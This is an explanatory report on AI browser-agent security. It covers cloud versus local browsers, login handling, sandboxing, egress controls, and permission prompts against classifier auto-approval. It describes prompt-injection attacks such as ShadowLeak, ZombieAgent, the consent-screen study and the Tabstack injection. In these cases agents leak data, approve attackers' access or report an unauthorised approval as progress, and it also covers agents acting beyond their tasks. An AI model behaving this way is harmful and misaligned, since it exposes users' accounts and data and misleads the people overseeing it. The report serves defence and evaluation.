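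When the browser runs in a provider's cloud, the provider holds the login sessions, and tasks continue with nobody watching. The customer's own security tools can't monitor the tasks either. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* advises companies that must monitor employees' computers to consider this limitation before adopting Cowork.

*Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* considers local logins the most secure, because a hijacked agent can then reach only the sessions on one device. But many people's devices are signed in to nearly everything, while ChatGPT Work's cloud browser starts with no logins. If an attacker hijacks the agent, the damage depends more on how many accounts are signed in than on where the browser runs. The location matters more if someone breaks into the provider's systems, which may hold many customers' sessions.

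### How logins get into the cloud

The cloud browser couldn't sign in to websites when OpenAI introduced it in July 2026. It worked only on public pages, and a task stopped if a site asked for a password, according to OpenAI's help page at the time. An attacker could still have tried to steal information from the conversation or from connected apps, but the browser had no signed-in accounts to misuse.

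OpenAI added sign-in the following month. When ChatGPT reaches a login page, a separate model checks the page for signs of phishing, and ChatGPT then pauses and shows the user a form. OpenAI says the username and password go straight to the remote browser without passing through the model, and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. The saved session isn't tied to one device. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that after the reviewer signed in to two sites from an iPhone, both logins also worked in ChatGPT from a Mac.

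Some logins may require more than filling in a form, such as a passkey, a company's single sign-on page or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to show that the visitor is human). In these cases, the provider streams a live view of the cloud browser to the user, who completes the step by hand and returns control to the agent. Cursor, Devin, Replit and ChatGPT Work use this method, according to *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live*. The MacStories reviewer used it to get past a CAPTCHA on an iPhone, but the takeover screen sometimes froze on the Mac.

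A takeover lets a person handle the login but doesn't limit what the agent does afterwards. With single sign-on, that one login may open many of an employee's work applications. xAI aptly compares signing in on a Grok Bot computer to enrolling a new laptop, since both can give broad access.

Browser Use Cloud avoids the login step by copying sessions from the user's computer. Browser Use's *Profile Use* (2025) announced that cloud agents could use the sessions, cookies and preferences in a local Chrome profile. *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* says the copy includes saved passwords, but Browser Use's *Sync local and cloud cookies* describes copying only cookies, for accounts the user chooses. That choice largely determines how much damage an attack can do. If a user copies cookies for ten accounts and then asks the agent to check their LinkedIn messages, a hostile message could give an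 attacker access to the other nine. The sites may not ask for a second factor, because the cookies come from logins the user has already completed.

Other companies let several people's agents share a saved login. H Company, which makes browser agents, lets any agent in an organisation load any of the organisation's saved browser profiles, so a hijacked agent could use a session that another employee created. H Company tells customers not to upload their personal Chrome directory, which holds cookies, saved logins and extensions.

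On Grok Bot, a user's bots share a computer, and any of them can use the command-line credentials that are also stored on it. Each bot has its own screen, but xAI's *Use the computer and apps* describes the screens as "separate work surfaces, not separate security boundaries". Passwords come from an encrypted store or a form, and the model doesn't see them. In some chats, it can see a saved payment card's number and security code so that it can type them at a checkout. It can also read one-time login codes from a connected mailbox, so a site's request for a code doesn't always bring the user back to check what is happening.

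1Password, which makes a password manager, offers a more selective method with Browserbase, a company that runs cloud browsers for developers. In *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, Wang (2025) explains that when the agent needs to sign in, it tells 1Password, which finds the right login and asks the user to approve or refuse the request. If the user approves, 1Password sends the login through an encrypted channel to its extension in the remote browser, and the extension fills it in. Because each login requires the user's approval, an attacker shouldn't be able to take over the whole vault the way Zenity did through Comet.

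| How the login gets there | What an attacker could use after hijacking the agent |
|---|---|
| Sign-in form (ChatGPT Work) | Every site with a session that is still active, including sessions from earlier tasks |
| Human takeover | The account the user opened, or every application behind a single sign-on |
| Copied sessions (Browser Use Cloud) | All the copied accounts, from the start of the task |
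| Shared computer (Grok Bot) | The logins and files of all the user's bots, and possibly a saved payment card |
| Approval for each login (1Password with Browserbase) | The approved account, plus any others still signed in from the same browser session |

### Misuse of a signed-in account

Hiding a password from the model keeps an attacker from learning it and signing in from another computer, but it doesn't stop misuse of the session that the password opens.

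In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested how much an attacker could do with such a session. Many online services have a consent screen where the account holder can let another company's application use the account. The screen relies on the account holder pressing the button in person. In Hossen's main example, a user asked an agent to read a page about exporting billing data and summarise the next steps. A note on the page led the agent to a consent screen, where it approved a stranger's application. It then reported the approval to the user as progress.

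In a second scenario, the user asked the agent to finish setting up a billing system, and the page made it register an outside address to receive the account's future billing events. Across both scenarios, agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 took the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. When Hossen replaced the hostile note with a harmless one, none of 92 runs led to an approval or registration.

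Telling the model that only the user could authorise access didn't reliably help. Claude Haiku 4.5 still granted access in 7 of 10 runs. The same instruction reduced this to 1 in 10 on another version of the pages, which labelled the parties more plainly. A developer who had tested only that version would have greatly overestimated the instruction's effect.

Hossen ran the experiment on a test server that treated the agent as already signed in and never asked for a password again. A real service that did ask might stop the attack, if the user noticed what the request was for. The models were also less resistant than the best current ones, and the agents lacked Anthropic's probes and action classifier. The study is therefore better evidence of what an attacker can do with a session than of how often current products would fail.

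The damage can also outlast the session. An application that has gained access to an account normally keeps that access after the browser signs out, so clearing the cloud browser's cookies wouldn't remove it. The user would have to revoke the application's access in the account's settings.

Hossen then moved the check from the model to the service. Before the agent started, the server received a list of exactly what the user's task allowed, such as access for one named application to one named account. The agents still followed the hostile note and sent the request in all 70 attack runs, but the server rejected every one and allowed all 73 legitimate requests. A cloud provider can't add this defence alone, because each website would have to accept and enforce such a list. Someone would also have to turn the user's request into the list correctly.

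### Data leaving from the provider's servers

ShadowLeak is an early example of a theft that took place entirely in a provider's cloud. Radware, a security company that sells protection for AI agents, carried it out in 2025 against Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads many sources and writes a report. The user had connected a Gmail account and asked for research on the day's emails. An email from the attacker led the agent to send an employee's name and home address to the attacker's server.

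The request left from OpenAI's network, so the employer's web filters and endpoint monitoring had nothing to detect, and nothing appeared on the user's screen. Earlier attacks of this kind had relied on the user's device loading an image from the attacker. OpenAI had restricted the addresses such images could come from, but Radware's *ShadowLeak* found no comparable restriction on the pages the agent could open from the cloud. Radware reports that the final version of the attack succeeded every time but does not give the number of attempts.

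Radware reported the problem on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The public learned of it on September 18 (Paganini, 2025, *ShadowLeak*).

An earlier fix by OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so that it couldn't attach private data to them. But on September 26, Radware reported a new attack, ZombieAgent, that stole data from a mailbox without altering any addresses. The data again left from OpenAI's servers. In another version, a file that the user shared with ChatGPT planted instructions in its memory, which keeps facts from one chat to the next. Information from the user's later conversations then leaked too, even in new chats. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI fixed the problem on December 16, nearly 12 weeks after the report. Radware published the attack in January 2026.

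OpenAI described a broader defence later that month in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). OpenAI keeps its own index of web pages, and ChatGPT can freely open any address already in it. The system treats an address the model has just made up as suspect, because it might contain private data. OpenAI says that when the system detects that information from the conversation would go to another party, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the request. The defence covers searches and page visits in Deep Research.

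The security blog Embrace The Red concluded that attacks have become harder but the problem isn't solved. Checking addresses also doesn't stop an agent that can fill in forms and send messages from giving away private data on a page with an ordinary address. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser has to fill in forms to be useful.

Anthropic has had a similar problem. Willison had admired how Claude's web-fetching tool was designed to prevent exfiltration, but in 2026 he reported that Ayush Paul had found a hole in the design.

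### Containing a cloud-hosted agent

A provider can limit the damage from a hijacked task by running the next one in a new environment. Anthropic creates a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) at the start of each Cowork cloud session and destroys it at the end, so a malicious program left by one task would be gone before the next. With Grok Bot, by contrast, even a reset rebuilds the computer from the user's saved data.

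A new environment doesn't protect accounts if the provider loads the old logins into it. AWS's *Using browser profiles* describes this as a convenience, because a developer can sign in once, save the cookies and start later sessions already signed in. A new browser also wouldn't have stopped ZombieAgent's later leaks, because the hostile instructions were in the user's ChatGPT memory.

Short login sessions help for the same reason that signing out does in a local browser. The website usually decides when a session expires, but a cloud provider can make it last longer. H Company, for example, can save the updated cookies after each task so that a profile's logins don't expire. This spares the user from signing in again, but it also leaves those logins available to an attacker who hijacks a later task. ChatGPT Work lets users clear cookies one site at a time, so someone who has finished with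 their bank can remove that login and keep the rest.

Companies that use single sign-on can end an employee's sessions on the Grok Bot computer by revoking the employee's access in the company's login system, according to xAI. Stopping the computer from the administrator's dashboard doesn't end them, because its disk is kept and the next session starts from it. Deleting a bot can also leave its logins and files behind, according to xAI's *Frequently asked questions*.

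A provider can separate its users from each other without separating one user's tasks. Grok Bot gives each user a virtual machine with its own operating system kernel, so one user's hijacked bot shouldn't be able to reach another user's machine. There is no such barrier between bots belonging to the same user, so Cursor's *Grok Bot security FAQ* recommends a separate Cursor user for work that needs its own logins. For example, a company could use one account for the bot that reads public sales enquiries and another for the bot that pays suppliers.

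Egress control can stop a hijacked agent from sending data to an attacker's server, but the settings differ greatly between products. Traffic from a Cowork sandbox has to pass through a proxy that allows only approved destinations. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, where the code inside can't change it. Enterprise organisations start with no network access. Grok Bot allows every destination by default, and only administrators at Enterprise customers can change this.

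Grok Bot's administrators can list either the sites to allow or the sites to block. xAI calls the blocking option "best effort, not a security boundary", because requests that use an IP address instead of a site name get through. A list of allowed sites is stronger, but by default it doesn't cover connected apps. Those connections leave from Cursor's servers, not the user's cloud computer, so the administrator has to turn on a second setting to cover them. Otherwise, a connected app could send data to sites that the browser can't reach.

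An agent that books travel or compares products may need to visit sites that nobody could list in advance. By default, ChatGPT Work asks the user before it opens a new site, which is a looser limit than a fixed list of approved sites. For companies that build their own agents, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends allowing only approved destinations and using separate environments for workloads that must not share data.

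### What the customer can verify

Customers can test some of these limits. An administrator can ask the agent to open a forbidden site, then try to reach the same service through a connected app. A user who has cleared a login can send the agent back to the site to see whether it is still signed in. Many websites also list an account's active sessions, so the user can check without relying on the AI provider.

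A customer can check what an agent did only if it has the right logs. Grok Bot's audit log, available only to Enterprise customers, records events such as someone creating a bot or changing its access. The bot's own actions go into a separate record, which is off by default and lasts 90 days. A company has to set up an export to receive these records in its own systems. If money went missing, a company with only the audit log might learn that a bot existed at the time, but not what the bot did. Anthropic makes Cowork activity available through its Compliance API, a service for retrieving records, and lets Team and Enterprise administrators export activity data for monitoring.

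The provider writes these logs, so a customer can't be sure they are complete. The customer can compare them with the records of its own websites, where OpenAI's signatures help identify visits from ChatGPT's cloud browser. For visits to other companies' websites, it usually has only the activity history shown in the account.

Checking that passwords never reach the model is harder. Grok Bot offers Enterprise customers a partial way to test this with a beta feature that sends each request to the customer's own security server before it goes to the model. The customer can sign in with a dummy password and look for it in those requests. The customer can also block requests, although new installations start in a mode that only records what they would have blocked.

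Customers have to trust the provider to keep users separate and delete old environments. Cursor doesn't let customers run Grok Bot on their own hardware, where they could inspect it. Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, holds international certifications for information security and AI management that cover Grok Bot. An outside auditor has therefore examined how the company manages these risks, but the isolation could still have flaws.

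1Password's encryption lets fewer systems read a password on its way to the cloud, but the remote browser still has to enter the readable password into the page. Browserbase's *Secure credentials for AI agents* states that the company's logs don't expose the password. A customer can search the logs it receives for a test password, but can't search Browserbase's internal logs.

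## What does isolating the agent on the user's own machine protect?

Isolating the agent on the user's own machine puts a barrier between it and the rest of the computer, including the user's documents and other programs. Without that barrier, a hijacked agent might reach them, as the one Zenity hijacked did through Comet. Running the agent locally also requires less trust in a provider, because the browser and its login sessions stay on a computer the user controls.

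The barrier protects the computer and its files, but not accounts the user has signed in to on the agent's side. Suppose a user runs a browser in a virtual machine and signs in to webmail there so that an agent can sort the inbox. If a hostile email takes over the agent, the attacker can't open the tax returns on the laptop, but can read the mail, forward it and request password resets for other accounts. The barrier also doesn't protect other people's websites from the agent. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real websites.

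### From a separate profile to a virtual machine

The weakest form of isolation is a separate browser profile. Anthropic's *Desktop application* describes one in Claude Code, whose built-in browser starts without the user's saved logins or history. Anthropic recommends this browser for sites that don't need the user's identity. Users can choose whether its sessions persist, according to 9to5Mac. A profile separates only the data inside the browser, so it would not have stopped BragJack from reading local files.

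Stronger forms of isolation restrict the program as well as its data. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* compares four of them. An operating-system sandbox stops a program from opening files outside approved folders and sends its traffic through a proxy that allows only approved sites. A container gives the program its own view of files, processes and the network. Both share the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices, so a kernel flaw could let a hijacked program escape. gVisor adds a layer to containers that handles most of a program's requests before they reach that kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel.

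| Isolation | What it keeps from a hijacked agent | What could still expose the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate browser profile | The everyday browser's cookies, history, saved passwords and extensions | A flaw in the browser, or a browser feature that reads local files |
| Operating-system sandbox | Files outside approved folders and sites outside an approved list | A flaw in the shared kernel |
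| Container | The computer's other files and processes, if set up well | A flaw in the shared kernel, or a careless setup |
| Container with gVisor | The same, plus most direct contact with the kernel | A flaw in gVisor, or a careless setup |
| Virtual machine | The computer's files, programs and kernel | A flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine |

None of these stops an attacker from using an account that is signed in inside the isolated environment.

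More isolation usually slows programs down. With gVisor, programs that open and close many files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Anthropic also warns that a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because the virtual machine's security depends on the hypervisor (the software that runs it) and on the simulated devices.

Users and administrators also deliberately let the agent reach some files and networks outside the barrier, because it can do little without them. Even read-only access to a project folder can expose passwords and keys that developers have left in configuration files. Anthropic recommends keeping such secrets outside the barrier and having a proxy add them to the agent's outgoing requests. As with passwords hidden from the model, this prevents an attacker from stealing the secrets but not from misusing them through the agent.

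### Three designs for three Anthropic products

In its May 2026 containment report, Anthropic explains that it isolated three of its products differently, based largely on where each agent ran and how well its users could judge what it was about to do.

In Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary gVisor container on the company's servers. The container mainly protects Anthropic's own systems and isolates customers from one another.

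Claude Code runs on a developer's computer and needs the developer's files, command line and network connection. Anthropic reasoned that most developers can read a command and tell whether it is dangerous, so the first version could read files freely but asked permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users soon paid less attention to these requests, and Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox. The sandbox lets Claude change files only in the project's workspace and blocks network access by default.

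Claude Cowork is for office work, and Anthropic didn't expect its users to judge whether a command that deletes files was safe. It wanted protection that didn't depend on what the user clicked, so the first version ran entirely inside a virtual machine. On the user's computer, the virtual machine could access only the folder the user had chosen and a Claude settings folder. Login credentials stayed outside, in the operating system's password store. A user could share a folder as read-only, or let Claude change files but not delete them.

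Pluto Security analyzed Cowork's local version and judged the virtual machine well isolated from the rest of the computer but too permissive inside. The program managing the agent had full administrative rights within the virtual machine, so a hijacked agent could reach every file in a shared folder. Pluto Security advises users to create a dedicated folder for Cowork and never to share their home directory. Users can now expose far more files than they could when Cowork launched. Since September 4, 2026, they have been able to connect their home folder or a whole drive, though an administrator can limit the choice, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026).

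Anthropic later moved part of Cowork out of the virtual machine because the whole product was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. In local sessions, the agent loop, which passes requests to the model and carries out its decisions, now runs directly on the user's computer, and only commands and code run inside the virtual machine. Anthropic says the change had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still limits what that code can reach. This is true of the code, but Claude's file tools and web fetches now also run outside the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's architecture overview, permission checks in the desktop app restrict them, so a mistake in those checks could expose files that the hypervisor would once have protected.

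### Which boundaries held

The hypervisor, gVisor and the Linux system call filter did not fail in the deployments that Anthropic describes. Security researchers and attackers had been testing them for years before anyone used them to contain AI agents. The failures were in newer software that Anthropic had written around these components.

Claude Code, for example, used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project to review it could run the stranger's commands just by opening it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading the settings.

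During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like routine work but included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts, and no effective barrier was in place to stop it. Because the instructions came from the user, an action classifier would have had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network destinations could have stopped the theft.

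### A leak through a permitted destination

Limits on network destinations can fail too. Anthropic's report describes an attack in which Claude uploaded files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The attack matches PromptArmor's theft of files from Cowork.

Cowork's egress proxy let the upload through because the destination was on its approved list. Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic's own service, so the list had to include that address, which also accepts file uploads from any Anthropic customer. The virtual machine worked as designed and kept Claude away from the rest of the computer, but the attacker still got the files.

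Anthropic now considers an approved address a "capability grant", because approving an address also approves everything an agent can do there. It had previously thought of the list as a set of places Claude could connect to. A company that approves a file-sharing site so that its agent can download documents has usually also approved uploads, including uploads to a stranger's account.

To fix the leak, Anthropic put a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the access token issued to that virtual machine, so an upload with an attacker's key fails. The check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from another customer.

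This fix works when the attacker needs a different account from the user's. It doesn't help with webmail, where the agent would use the user's own account both to answer a colleague and to forward confidential files to an attacker. Both actions use the correct address and login, and only the recipient of the second is wrong.

An approved list also restricts only the traffic checked against it. According to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, the list in the government edition of Claude's desktop app applies to commands in the virtual machine and to the tool that fetches web pages, but not to web searches or connected services. Pluto Security found the same gap for web searches in the ordinary version and recommends turning search off unless a task needs it. Trail of Bits pointed out that even a search can carry private data to someone who can observe it.

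### Security software outside the virtual machine

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch for signs of an attack. When these companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked Anthropic why the software couldn't monitor what Claude was doing. Claude runs in a virtual machine that isolates it from the rest of the computer, and this isolation also blocks the EDR software, which detects the virtual machine as a single program but can't inspect what happens inside it.

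Anthropic acknowledges that the event logs administrators can export are not the same as live monitoring. EDR software might have raised an alarm as soon as a hijacked agent copied a folder, but a log helps only when somebody reads it. Harmonic Security advises companies to build their monitoring around the exported records and to turn on Anthropic's Compliance API before the first trial of Cowork, because the API starts recording activity only when a company enables it.

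Cowork's local version also kept detailed logs on the user's computer. Pluto Security found that some of them remained after the user deleted the session, and that any user or program on the computer could read them. The logs would help an investigator after an attack, but an intruder could also get private information from them without accessing the agent.

### Is Cowork's browser inside the virtual machine?

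Most individual subscribers no longer use the local virtual machine. Since October 6, 2026, new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run in Anthropic's cloud. Users can't switch back, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. Tasks already started on a user's computer stay there. Organisations with existing desktop installations can still run tasks locally, and the government edition always runs commands and code in a local virtual machine.

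Cowork's built-in browser runs on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine. Anthropic's architecture overview doesn't state this directly, but it describes the virtual machine as running only commands and code that Claude writes. According to Anthropic's support page, the browser "lives in the desktop app".

The built-in browser is therefore separate from the user's everyday browser, much as a second profile would be. Claude can't see the user's tabs, bookmarks or saved passwords there. But the built-in browser runs outside the virtual machine, so the virtual machine would not contain an attack that exploited a flaw in the browser itself. A buyer who reads that Cowork uses a virtual machine could easily assume that it contains the web browsing too.

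Claude in Chrome also runs outside the virtual machine. Pluto Security says browser automation is arguably Cowork's highest-risk capability, partly because it uses the user's own logins. The built-in browser is a clear improvement for tasks that need few or no logins. Administrators can restrict both browsers with one list of allowed and blocked sites, according to Anthropic's guide for organisations.

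The agent can carry data across these barriers. In a single session, Claude can read a spreadsheet in a connected folder, run code on it in the sandbox and type the result into a website. A user who wants sales figures entered in a supplier's portal needs it to do all three. The barriers make it harder for malicious code to break out, but an attacker who took over the agent through a hostile page might not need code and could try to send the spreadsheet out by the same route. Harmonic Security notes that Cowork does not require separate approval for each transfer between files and browsers.

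Computer use, in which Claude clicks and types on the user's desktop, bypasses the isolation. Anthropic warns in its safety guide that the feature lacks the permission checks on Cowork's other tools. There is also no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications, so a user who chose the built-in browser for safety could lose much of that protection by turning on computer use.

### Importing logins into the isolated browser

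The built-in browser starts with no logins, but the first time it opens, it offers to import cookies from the user's everyday browser. The user can choose the sites one by one. Sources differ on which sites are preselected because Anthropic changed the default.

When the browser launched in August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* said that banking, email and single sign-on sites were left out unless the user chose them. The August 26 support page had the same default, with these sites described as ones that "stay unchecked by default" (Anthropic). According to the current support page, every site starts selected and the user has to clear the unwanted ones, with banking, email and sign-in sites now labeled and listed first (Anthropic). Harmonic Security's guide, last updated on September 14, still gives the older default.

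The labels make the risky choices easier to see, but a user in a hurry can now copy every listed login by accepting the default. The isolated browser would then be signed in to most of the same accounts as the everyday one, so an attacker who took over the agent could misuse the user's email or bank account almost as easily as through Claude in Chrome.

Skipping the import and signing in only to the sites a task needs is safer, but those logins still carry over to later tasks. A user who signs in to a supplier's portal in March to collect one invoice may have forgotten that login by the time a hostile page takes over a task in April.

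Companies can turn off cookie import, which is on by default on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans except in organisations that have enabled the HIPAA settings. According to Anthropic, turning it off doesn't remove cookies that employees have already imported. Those stay until they expire or the employee clears the browsing data.

### A local model can still follow hostile instructions

In all of these Anthropic products, the model runs on a server even when the browser is local. Running the model on the user's computer too would keep web page contents away from a provider but would not prevent prompt injection. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* reported successful attacks in June 2026 on a cloud service and on a program whose model runs entirely on the user's device. Brave makes a browser with its own AI assistant, so it competes with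 some of the products it tests.

Mozilla's Tabstack is a cloud service that developers use to let AI agents browse the web. Brave asked it to summarise a page that contained hidden instructions. Instead of producing the summary, Tabstack went to another site, entered the conversation into a form there and submitted it to Brave's server without asking for confirmation.

The local program was Cotypist, a Mac writing assistant that suggests the user's next words. It isn't a browser agent and can't open sites or send messages. Instructions hidden in a document on the computer made it suggest false content and show the user's login credentials as suggestions. The user had to press a key to accept a suggestion, so the attacker couldn't make Cotypist send the credentials anywhere on its own.

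Both models read the user's material and the attacker's text together, and both followed the attacker's instructions. Brave says local models are usually less powerful and so may be worse at recognising malicious instructions. Its tests don't measure that, since they cover one product of each kind and give no success rates. The damage differed because the two programs could do different things. If Cotypist's model had been able to control a signed-in browser, running it locally would not have kept the credentials on the computer.

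Brave reported the Tabstack flaw on May 13, and by June 1 Mozilla had fixed it and Brave had checked the fix. According to Mozilla's *Hardening AI Web Agents*, its engineers assumed that hostile text would sometimes fool the model, so they added a check between the model's decisions and the browser. The agent can still use search boxes and date pickers, but the check stops it from filling in free-text or sensitive fields without approval and from submitting forms that contain unapproved data.

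Unlike a virtual machine, this check limits what the agent can do on a website, and it works wherever the browser runs. But it also blocks some legitimate work. An agent that books a table has to type the user's name and telephone number into the restaurant's form, so the developer would first have to add the restaurant's site to a list of trusted hosts. The check no longer protects the user on the sites on that list.

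## Do permission prompts and automatic approvals keep the user in control?

Most browser agents stop at certain points to ask the user for permission. This protects the user only if the question covers the harmful part of the action and the user thinks before answering. Neither condition holds reliably. Since August 2026, Anthropic's Chrome extension has by default let a separate model approve actions in the user's place.

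### Site, action, data or task

A permission can cover a site, a type of action, a piece of data or a whole task. Suppose a user gives an agent access to their webmail to answer a colleague's question about a contract, and a hostile email in the inbox contains instructions to forward the contract to a stranger. Permission to use the site allows both the reply and the theft, as does approving the site as a network destination. Permission to send email also allows both, because it doesn't specify who may receive what.

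A permission that covers only specific data could limit the agent to the colleague's conversation. The agent would then never read the hostile email, unless the attacker was part of that conversation. But this limit wouldn't suit a user who wanted the agent to sort the whole inbox.

When the user approves the whole task of answering the colleague, that approval does not in principle cover forwarding the document. But a person or a model still has to decide whether each action belongs to the task. The user could judge this most easily if a prompt showed the document and the recipient just before the agent sent the message.

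*AC4A* (2026) describes a research system with permissions for particular data. A user can write, for example, that the agent may see the calendar for July, and a language model turns the sentence into a formal permission for the user to check. Permissions can overlap, so removing one doesn't always end the access it gave, and the user has to keep track of the others.

### What Claude, Chrome and Edge ask about

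Commercial browser agents mostly combine permissions for sites with permissions for types of action. The table shows the main limits that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft describe.

| Product | Asks the user before | Refuses or leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Opening financial sites, downloading files, entering sensitive information, granting authorisations | Purchases, new accounts, permanent deletions, adult and piracy sites |
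| Chrome auto browse | Opening banking and medical sites, signing in with the password manager, sending messages, submitting forms | Final step of a payment, accepting terms of service, new accounts |
| Edge with Copilot | Opening email, banking and health sites, continuing on a site that seems unrelated to the task | Use of saved passwords and autofill data, adult and gambling sites |

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode in which Claude asks before each action. The user can allow the action once, allow all actions on that website, or refuse. Even if the user allows all actions on a site, Claude still asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorisation. Sending an email isn't on that list, so a user who allows all actions on their webmail site may also have allowed the agent to forward a contract.

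The guide also prohibits Claude from "completing instructions from emails or web content". No fixed rule can enforce this, because software outside the model can't detect whether an instruction on a page influenced an action. The permissions guide lets Claude enter sensitive data with the user's consent, but Anthropic's safety guide prohibits this.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two kinds of check behind Chrome's confirmations. Before the agent opens a bank's website, the browser looks the site up in a fixed list, so a misled model can't skip the confirmation. Before a purchase or message, the agent "will try to pause", which depends on software recognising that a click has serious consequences. Google's help page likewise says only that Gemini "aims to ask" before it sends a message. In the webmail example, a confirmation before sending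 is much more useful than one about the site, but it is less certain to appear.

Chrome users also review a plan before a task starts. At that point, Google warns them that Gemini will choose which sites to use and may share personal information with those sites.

According to Microsoft, Edge doesn't give Copilot any access to saved passwords or autofill data. In the business version, however, the agent can use passwords and payment methods from the browser's wallet with explicit permission, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Requiring permission is weaker protection than a block the user can't override, because a user in a hurry can grant permission without thinking.

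Microsoft's *considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025) describes another kind of prompt, in which a second model checks for signs that the agent has drifted from its task. In one example, Edge displays a prompt asking the user whether to continue because Wikipedia might be unrelated to the request. This check could catch an agent on its way to an attacker's site, but it would be less likely to catch one that forwards a contract from the webmail site the user told the agent to visit.

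### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many actions pay less attention to each one, which security researchers call approval fatigue. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most of the commands were probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them and only 3% of its requests to take a single action. They may reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job rather than because it is dangerous, but they have at least read it. Claude in Chrome's older side panel showed a plan before starting, but the newer one, which runs as a Cowork session, doesn't.

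Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue made the testers worse, but most missed the command even early in a session. They may have been less careful than usual because their own files weren't at risk.

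Those results come from coding, where a prompt may show a command that is hard to read. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied everyday tasks and people who didn't work in software. The 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

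| How permission worked | Prompts per participant | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user | 10 | 53.9% |
| The user set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and private data | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The reviewing model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so each one that went ahead in that group had a participant's approval. Prompting users about the right actions did not stop all of them.

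The rules did worst, mainly because participants seldom used them to allow or block actions in advance. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Although they saw fewer prompts, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about, a higher share than in either of the other groups.

Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control even though some groups were considerably better protected than others, so feeling in control is weak evidence of being protected.

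Yan's measure counts any action outside the assigned task, including some harmless ones. For example, most participants were happy for the agent to phone the airport and confirm a flight. No real money or messages were at stake. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the rules did reliably worse than approving every action, but not reliably worse than the model's review.

### A model approves in the user's place

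One way to reduce approval fatigue is to require fewer approvals. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. This is harder in a signed-in browser, because the dangerous actions take place on the same sites as the useful ones.

For Claude in Chrome, Anthropic chose automatic approval, in which the action classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. If the blocks continue, Claude goes back to asking about every step. Users can return to manual approval in the settings. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic approval would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

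The main advantage of a classifier is that it doesn't get tired. In the study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, however long the session lasted. It stopped 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed, so having them review everything it allowed would still have let 110 through.

That compares the classifier with inattentive people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls automatic approval "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. For Claude in Chrome, it advises users to stay close, or switch to manual approval, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

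Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for risky work.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But Willison points to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Willison would prefer agents that can't reach harmful tools or data at all.

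### What the user gives up

A classifier can use only the information in the session. A user who reads the permission prompt may also know that a colleague left the company last week and shouldn't receive a contract, or that a supplier never changes its bank details by email. The classifier can't take such facts into account unless somebody has told the agent.

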